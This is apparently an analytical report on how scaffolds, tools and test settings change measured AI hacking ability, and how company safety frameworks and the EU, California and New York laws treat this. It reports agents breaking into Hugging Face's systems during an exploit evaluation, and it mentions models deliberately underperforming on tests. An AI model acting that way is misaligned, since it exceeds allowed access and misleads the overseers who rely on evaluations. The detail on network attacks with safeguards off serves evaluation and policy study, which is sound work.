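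AISLE did ask its models about exploits. It told them how FreeBSD was protected and asked whether an attacker could use the flaw, and they reasoned well. When it then described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome, none of them thought of Mythos's solution. Several suggested other solutions, but AISLE never tested these, so nobody knows whether they would work.

Fort accepts that Mythos may have a real advantage in this kind of inventive engineering. He expects that tools would narrow the gap, and argues that defenders need such engineering less often than reliable detection and repair. This is a fair point about defence, but Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what attackers might do with it.

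Building an exploit also helps check a suspected flaw. As Semgrep notes, a working exploit proves that the flaw is real, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that the code is safe. A model that can build exploits can therefore remove many of its own false alarms, while a weaker one needs a person or a scaffold to do so. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models*, which tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, reports that public models already have the main abilities needed for this work, but that getting them to work reliably is still difficult.

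The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a more even comparison for open models by giving every model five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 isn't a small model like most of AISLE's, but the result suggests that any advantage Mythos had in April would not last long.

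### One model in three security scaffolds

By August, outsiders could use Mythos through Claude Security, Anthropic's scaffold for finding flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested it on four codebases with 144 known examples of one common type of access-control flaw. Semgrep measured *precision*, the share of reported flaws that are real, and *recall*, the share of real flaws that the system reports.

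| | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos in Claude Security | 80.0 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 | 24.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9 | 6.7 |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws. Of the 16 other models that Semgrep ran with a standard prompt, 14 found more. Claude Security looks for many types of flaw and this test counted only one, so the result doesn't show that Mythos is worse at security than GLM 5.2. Semgrep also used a language model to grade the Mythos reports but exact matching to grade the other models' results. It acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effect of Mythos from that of the scaffold.

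Semgrep could do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. In one of them, Sol did worse than Mythos. Semgrep concludes that the scaffold affects recall more than the model does, but the margin is narrow, since recall among the models with a standard prompt ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%, a factor of 5.7. One of the scaffolds was also Semgrep's own product, which uses the company's experience of code analysis to select the code that the model sees. As with the coding agents, whether the scaffold or the model matters more depends on which models and scaffolds the testers include.

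### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute also tests whether models can attack a whole network. In these tests nobody isolates the relevant code, so the model has to plan the attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the difference.

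Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so more tokens would probably have helped. A month later, a newer version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a planted route for attackers to find. For its next test, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from December, with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off and no human help:

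| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. An infrastructure fault ended the twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Both Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

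This is strong evidence of a difference between models only if Sol had a comparable scaffold and budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed account of the test, doesn't give the scaffold or token limit for any of the three. It reports the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Such a change could turn some failures into successes, but it would have to be very large to close the gap between no successes and 23 out of 23.

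Zero Energy is also a single network, which makes the contrast between models look all-or-nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. By this measure Astra is clearly stronger, but Sol could already do some of the same work.

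The institute used a wrong setting by mistake, which gave the models more initial access to the internal network than it had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test environment supplied part of the attack, much as AISLE supplied the search. If all three models had this head start, it can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. But because of it, the runs don't show whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside.

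Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with the design, warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. For the next version, the institute plans to run attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

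## What company safety frameworks test

OpenAI rated its Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk under its *safety framework*, a document in which an AI company lists the abilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model that crosses the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold needs them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose.

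The thresholds describe abilities in words, not as scores on particular tests. Evaluators therefore have to decide which tests, tools and scaffolds to use, and how much effort to put into eliciting those abilities. METR's survey of about a dozen companies' policies lists thorough elicitation and the timing of tests as separate common elements.

### The rules on paper

The table compares safety frameworks from OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (May 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but the May 2025 version had more explicit rules about elicitation.

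| | OpenAI | Anthropic (before 2026) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold names | Usually a model, once a "tool-augmented model" | An ability of a model | An ability of a model |
| Setup for testing | Best available scaffolds, strongest settings, almost no refusals | No safety training, basic fine-tuning, allowance for scaffolds and expert prompting | Suitable scaffolds and other additions |
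| Whose effort to match | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | A realistic attacker | People likely to build systems with the model |
| What leads to a new test | A significant change in deployment, or new methods "as needed" | A large rise in capability, or six months of better methods | Regular testing, with early alert levels |

None of these versions sets a token budget or a number of attempts. Each specifies whose effort evaluators should match, but evaluators must work out how many tokens and attempts that person could use.

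OpenAI's rules are the most demanding about scaffolds. Its tests should approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model, so evaluators use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They should also fine-tune the model (train it further) if OpenAI plans to release the weights, because outsiders could then do the same. OpenAI wants to measure the best score the model can reach within the adversary's budget.

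Refusals can change a model's score even on a test of plain questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it declined to fully answer about 16 of the questions, so the raw score reflected its safety training as well as its knowledge. Counting those questions as correct raises the score to 90%, and leaving them out raises it to about 86%, both above the warning level.

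Google DeepMind aims to cover the systems that people are likely to build with a model. This is broader than matching one adversary, but it gives evaluators less guidance on when they have tried hard enough. A model reaches the company's cyber threshold if the help it gives human attackers adds enough to high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm.

### The wording of the Critical cyber threshold

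OpenAI's framework sets two conditions for a Critical cyber rating, either of which is enough. The first is that "a tool-augmented model" can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that a model, given only a general goal, can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that Astra had crossed this threshold, begins the first condition with "The model" instead. It also explains the rating as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the standard doesn't seem to have changed with the wording. A bare model could hardly meet the condition anyway, because it can write an exploit as text, but something else has to run the exploit to show that it works.

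Neither wording specifies which tools count. The phrase "without human intervention" rules out expert help during the run, but it's less clear whether it rules out expertise written into the scaffold beforehand. A strict reading would exclude a setup that pointed the model to the flaw, as AISLE's test did. A scaffold with general rules for searching code is harder to exclude, because an attacker could use it too.

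The other thresholds differ in what they count as the system's capability. A model can reach the Critical threshold for biology if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process without human help. For self-improvement, one sign of a Critical level is a superhuman "research-scientist agent", which would normally include a scaffold. The High threshold for biology measures how much the model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Those tools included ordinary web search, so this threshold counts only the help a model adds beyond it.

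### What a failed test can rule out

Companies use elicitation to put an upper bound on what a misuser could get from a model. If skilled evaluators try hard and fail, a less skilled misuser will presumably fail too. OpenAI, however, calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Both can be right, because the upper bound covers only misusers less skilled than the evaluators.

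Let T be all the setups that the testers tried, including scaffolds, tools, budgets and further training, and let A be all the setups that a particular misuser could put together. The best result over T is a lower bound on the model's best possible result. It is an upper bound on the misuser's best result only if nothing in A is better than everything in T:

max over A ≤ max over T.

Testers can't check this directly because they can't list everything in A, so they have to argue for it. A company's evaluators know the model well, can switch off its refusals and often have a large computing budget. But there may be many misusers, and they can keep trying for months and use scaffolds that didn't exist when the company ran its test.

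Even with one fixed scaffold, five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Suppose a model can build a certain exploit in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no success, but a misuser who makes 100 has a 99% chance of at least one, and can recognise it because the exploit works.

That calculation applies only to the scaffold tested. More repeats in the basic setup would not have shown how well GLM 5.1 could repair code once testers let it edit files. A failed test therefore supports the claim that the model can't do the task with the effort the testers made. To conclude that a particular misuser couldn't get it to do the task either, a company needs evidence about how the misuser's effort compares with its own.

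A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If the model builds a working exploit in a fair test, it can do so in at least one setup, and testing with a better scaffold wouldn't change that. The tester still has to check that the setup didn't supply the hard part of the exploit and that the model didn't copy an answer.

### When a better scaffold appears

Even if a company tests a model properly before releasing it, someone may publish a much better scaffold six months later. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by allowing users to fine-tune it, releasing the weights or adding major features. It also requires one for a new agent that substantially advances the frontier. These rules cover scaffolds that OpenAI builds into its own products.

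For scaffolds that other people build, OpenAI commits in the framework only to monitoring new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". The framework sets no deadline and no size of improvement that would oblige the company to act. OpenAI can therefore ignore trivial changes, but outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken the commitment.

OpenAI's framework covers small updates to a released model if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company may need to run the tests to find out whether they have. The UK's AI Security Institute found such an increase in a later version of Claude Mythos Preview. The new version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute warned that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what frontier models can do.

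Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. Its first policy, in 2023, called for new evaluations every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. Anthropic also required a full assessment if a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method.

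Anthropic's old policy, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also left a margin for later improvements. A model could keep the basic safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", but the policy gave no figure for this distance. Evaluators had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. Evidence from coding agents suggests that a fixed margin would be difficult to choose, because the effect of a new scaffold varies so much.

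These rules belonged to a system of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required safeguards. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A margin for better scaffolds was important because it gave the company time to prepare.

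Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its policy in February, and version 3.4 has been in force since July 8. The current policy has no chapter on capability assessment. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, governance and *Risk Reports*, which have their own rules on timing and external review. The safety levels now appear in an appendix of notes. The six-month rule may not have survived this change. A regular risk report could serve the same purpose if it had to consider new scaffolds for models already in use, and it could also consider evidence that a fixed test would miss.

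Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions of its framework replaced these figures with regular testing and *alert thresholds*, which should give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. An alert threshold works as a margin only if evaluators set it low enough to allow for the scaffolds that will appear before that test.

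### What OpenAI ran on Astra

OpenAI began to treat Astra as potentially Critical before it had finished testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this preliminary view on August 7 and then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. On September 1 it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold under the framework's existing conditions.

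The next table lists what the text of OpenAI's system card discloses about four of its cyber tests and the main test by Irregular, an outside security company that evaluated Astra.

| Test | Scaffold and tools | Token or time limit | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Standard Codex scaffold, web access, up to 64 subagents | Not stated | Not stated |
| ExploitBench | Debugging tools, scaffold not named | Not stated | 5 per flaw |
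| ExploitGym | Offline, scaffold not named | Token limit of unstated size, no time limit | Not stated |
| SRE-Bench | Scaffold not named | Not stated | 1 and 4 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | No public internet, scaffold not named | Not stated | Not stated |

The attacks on real software match the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code, common research tools and a goal. Experts supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research, which removes much of the concern that hidden human expertise contributed to the results.

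After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

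These runs used OpenAI's standard coding product at a high effort setting, although the framework calls for the best scaffolds available. The standard product may have been the best scaffold, but the card doesn't report a comparison. The choice hardly matters for the rating here, because Astra succeeded and a better scaffold could only have strengthened the case for a Critical rating.

The rating required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the experts' tests covered one browser and one operating system. The request to adapt the browser attack was also a small human intervention, though it specified only the target and not the method. OpenAI's framework allows for such judgement because it treats test scores as indications and has the company's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group.

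### Why the automated scores need their settings

In ExploitBench, the agent tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw into one score. The agent gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt gains full control. Otherwise, it gets credit for every intermediate step that at least one attempt reached.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. But OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra had seen old flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and gained control by using a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

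ExploitGym would have counted an exploit of the remembered flaw as a failure, because a judge has to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. That rule is right for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but either flaw would serve an attacker. The two tests therefore measure slightly different things even when the model, tools and budget are the same.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline and didn't let agents install software. It had good reason to be careful, since its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running this same evaluation. But a real attacker would have internet access and could install any software. Such restrictions make testing safer but elicitation less thorough, and the more dangerous a model is, the more its testers may have to restrict the setup.

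The number of attempts matters most for comparisons with weaker models. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 tasks within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens. Sol might have closed some of the gap with 40 attempts, but the four-attempt results don't show how much.

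OpenAI reports that, under the ordinary safeguards of its public product, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit and Sol completed 5%. With Daybreak Blue, a program that gives approved defenders fuller access, Astra completed 92% and Sol 90%. Someone who tested only the ordinary product would have concluded that both models were poor at building exploits and that Astra was the weaker one. The fuller-access figures are the relevant ones for a threshold that determines which safeguards a model needs, because the ordinary figures already include the effect of safeguards.

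### An outside test with a different result

Irregular's results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is much stronger than Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For example, when Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, the testers had switched off the *sandbox*, the layer that keeps an attacker away from the rest of the computer.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra escaped the sandbox of an official browser release. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or Astra may have needed web access, dozens of subagents or 41 hours to succeed and Irregular may have given it less. Irregular's report describes its tasks clearly but doesn't give the scaffold, the token budget or the number of attempts, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

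On its own, Irregular's report supports the conclusion that Astra can break into a range of real systems, but not that it can't break into fully hardened ones. OpenAI's result is evidence that Astra can sometimes break into those too. Similarly, the tasks that neither model solved may still be within the models' ability.

The AI Security Institute discloses more about its tests on simulated networks. It plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens spent, so readers can see whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out. It also states how many runs each part of the curve is based on. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five that went on to 100 million, so the later part of its curve is less certain. Readers still can't use such a curve to predict the effect of a new scaffold.

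### Thresholds that Astra did not cross

Setup details matter more when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology, partly because the model fell short on four tests of predicting biological measurements, which OpenAI uses as stand-ins for the ability to design something dangerous. The table gives the better score where OpenAI tested both the ordinary Astra and a version trained not to refuse.

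| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra had tools in at least two of these tests. It could use Python and web search in the virus-shell test, and Python, standard sequence-analysis programs and several specialised biological models in the evolution test. OpenAI therefore didn't base its conclusion only on how the model performed without tools. The version trained not to refuse scored about the same as the ordinary one, sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower, so refusals don't seem to explain the low scores.

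These results are reasonable evidence that Astra would not make an expert much better at biological design in a similar setup. They are weaker evidence about an expert who fine-tuned a model on private data or built a scaffold for one problem. The warning levels are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. On the virus-shell test, Astra scored only 0.072 below the warning level, and a better scaffold might conceivably close that gap. It scored much further below the warning level on the coronavirus test.

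OpenAI's tests of self-improvement leave even more room for a stronger setup to raise the score. Astra solved 32 of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which was below the company's warning level for High capability. Another test gives the agent one processor and five hours to improve a small language model, half the time allowed in the original version. A third test uses data-science competitions. OpenAI first produces strong solutions using a scaffold with extra inference compute, then ranks the model's solutions against them, but the model has to work without that scaffold. Comparing the model with strong solutions is a sensible way to keep the test from becoming too easy, and it also means that OpenAI already had a more powerful setup than the one it scored.

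## What the law counts: models, systems and training compute

AI companies define their own thresholds by what a model can do, so they have to test a model to find out whether it has crossed one. Laws on advanced AI mostly start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This number doesn't change with the scaffold the model later runs in.

Three laws matter most here. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

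### Models and systems in the EU

The AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for systems. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A scaffold and its tools therefore normally belong to the system. An agent typically contains a model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

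The Act's duties to test for dangerous capabilities apply to the model. Its rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. A system can be "high-risk" because of its use in employment or law enforcement, for example, but a general research agent doesn't become high-risk just because it gets better at finding software vulnerabilities.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act's strictest model rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the current text, which applies this label to any model with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce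 its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Providers have to make this estimate before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross. The duty to notify can therefore arise before there is a model to test in any scaffold.

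The count includes fine-tuning and the computation a provider uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. It excludes computation used for evaluations and for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the provider uses to train a smaller one, a method called *distillation*. Computation used to teach a model to use Python would count, but computation the finished model uses to answer customers' questions would not, so a company could run its model ten times longer on each question without adding to the total.

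A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission strongly advises providers who make this argument to describe the tools they expect the model to use and the length of text it will handle. Tools can therefore matter in an appeal, although the original count doesn't include them.

### The tools criterion

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the number of users and the tools the model can access. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of these criteria, mentions "its level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The Service Desk says autonomy or tool use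 "can be decisive" in a designation.

The Act doesn't settle which tools a model "has access to". The phrase plainly covers a search engine that the provider builds into its own service. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to almost any tool. If all those tools counted, nearly every model that can call tools would have the same access, and the criterion would hardly distinguish between them. A workable reading would count the tools that people commonly connect to the model.

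Article 51 also allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the threshold. Doing so would bring the law closer to measuring capability, but the Commission would have to specify a scaffold, a token budget and a number of attempts for each benchmark. Otherwise, a company could keep its model below the threshold by testing it in a weak scaffold.

### Elicitation under the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider has to test it. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how, and sets out a way for providers to comply with the Act's safety duties. A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies by other means.

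Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter covers elicitation. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. The examples include changing the scaffold, tools and inference compute, fine-tuning the model, and improving the prompts.

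The "expected use context" includes systems that the provider plans or is considering, as well as systems that others have built around similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. If agents with web search are common, a provider can't satisfy the Code by testing its new model without search. The Code also lists access to extra tools and increased inference compute as examples of changes that can require a provider to update the model report it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

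This is the most explicit legal guidance on scaffolds in any of the three regimes, and it favors testing the model with the tools people will realistically give it. But like the companies' own frameworks, it sets no token budget or number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute cites flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and scoring over five attempts in weapons-related tests as examples of how companies have varied inference compute.

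### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's released model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

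If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁶ itself to cross the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead, which for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵. In this example, that is one thirtieth of the threshold for a company that knows the original figure.

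A scaffold uses no training compute, so by this test a company that adds one never becomes the model's provider, however much the score rises. The test is only indicative, but the guidelines also discuss modifying a model separately from building it into a system, and they treat a company that only builds it into a system as the provider of the system. That leaves only a weak argument that a scaffold that doubles a dangerous capability has significantly changed "capabilities". The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

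In one case, a company can become the provider of a model without changing the weights. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids anyone to distribute or use its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider. This is because of where the company sells the product, regardless of how the scaffold affects the model's score.

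### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the 10²⁵ presumption and the duties of systemic-risk providers are unchanged. Its recitals mention no change to the criteria for designating a model.

It also gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. This lets one authority look at a company's model and scaffold together. If an independent company builds the scaffold, a national authority will usually supervise the system while the AI Office supervises the model.

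The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When those rules apply, a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system will generally need a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical access the supplier will give. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. The guidelines could clarify the position of scaffold builders, but only for high-risk systems.

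### California and New York

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version that covered companies based on how much they spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The table compares the laws on the points that matter for scaffolds.

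| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Later fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Can make it a provider if it uses over a third of the original compute | Creates duties only if that company itself uses over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 |
| Tools | Can support a designation | Don't count | Don't count |
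| Inference compute for users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Neither state law has an elicitation standard like the Code's. SB 53 instead requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and to follow that description. If a company promises in its framework to retest its models whenever a much better scaffold appears, California can penalize it for failing to do so. A promise to reassess "as needed", like OpenAI's, would be much harder to enforce.

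### One scaffold under three laws

Suppose a large developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. A smaller company buys access, adds a search tool, and builds a scaffold in which ten copies of the model divide the work. It doesn't retrain the model. The score on a test of building software exploits rises from 30% to 60%.

In the EU, the developer should already have notified the Commission and evaluated its model. If it signed the Code and knew people were using similar scaffolds, it should have tested the model in one. It also has to keep assessing the model's risks after release, so once it learns of the new result, it may have to test again and update its report to the AI Office. The model rules don't require the smaller company to run the exploit test, or to tell anyone if it does. As the provider of a system, it has other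 duties, such as making sure users know they are dealing with an AI. If it sold the agent for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, even if the exploit score had stayed at 30%.

In California, the smaller company has no duties as a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The developer doesn't have to publish a new report, because it hasn't released a modified model. It would have to act only if its own framework called for a new assessment in these circumstances. A higher test score isn't a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, but if someone used the agent to cause a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. From January, the result in New York will be much the same, except that the developer will have 72 hours to report an incident.

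The outcome could be different if the developer itself had built the scaffold. In the EU, it would clearly have to consider the scaffold in its continuing risk assessment. In California, it would have to decide whether the product was a "substantially modified version" of its model, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides this.

Now suppose training took only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. None of the three laws would require anyone to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous capabilities, before or after the score doubled. The Commission could still designate the model, partly on the basis of its tools, but it would first have to find out about the result. If it did designate the model, the new duties would fall on the developer, not the company that built the scaffold.

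### The case for counting compute

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose this measure largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily. They know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and the guidelines allow their estimates to be off by 30%. A regulator can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

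Capability scores are much easier to dispute than training compute. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models fairly on ARC-AGI-3, where no legal duty depended on the answer. Companies would have far more reason to argue if a score decided whether they had to follow costly rules. A compute threshold also applies even if a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

The objection is that training compute doesn't reflect any of the gains described in the earlier cases. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same training compute. Distillation adds to the problem, because a small model can benefit from a large one whose training doesn't count.

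This objection is strongest for models below the threshold. Above it, the developer already has to assess the model's risks, and a better scaffold mainly affects how well the developer has to test. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers must run tests, but it can't replace those tests or show that a model below the threshold is safe.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that companies can raise a model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards by modifying it, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. Requiring all these companies to do full testing would be expensive for little benefit, because there are far more of them than there are frontier developers and most will never build anything dangerous. A duty to report a large jump on a dangerous task would cost less and would get the smaller company's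 result to the original developer, who in the example has to assess the risk but may otherwise never hear of the result.

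## Proposals for thresholds that allow for added tools

Training compute doesn't change when someone adds a tool to a finished model, and a company's own tests cover only the tools that its evaluators try. Some researchers have proposed setting thresholds lower to leave room for later tools. Others have proposed asking what a person with a stated amount of money and time could get from a model.

### Converting a tool's gain into training compute

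A tool might add 10 points on a mathematics test and 10 points on a test of general knowledge, but one gain may be much harder to get by other means. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

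1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure its score with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach that higher score without the tool.
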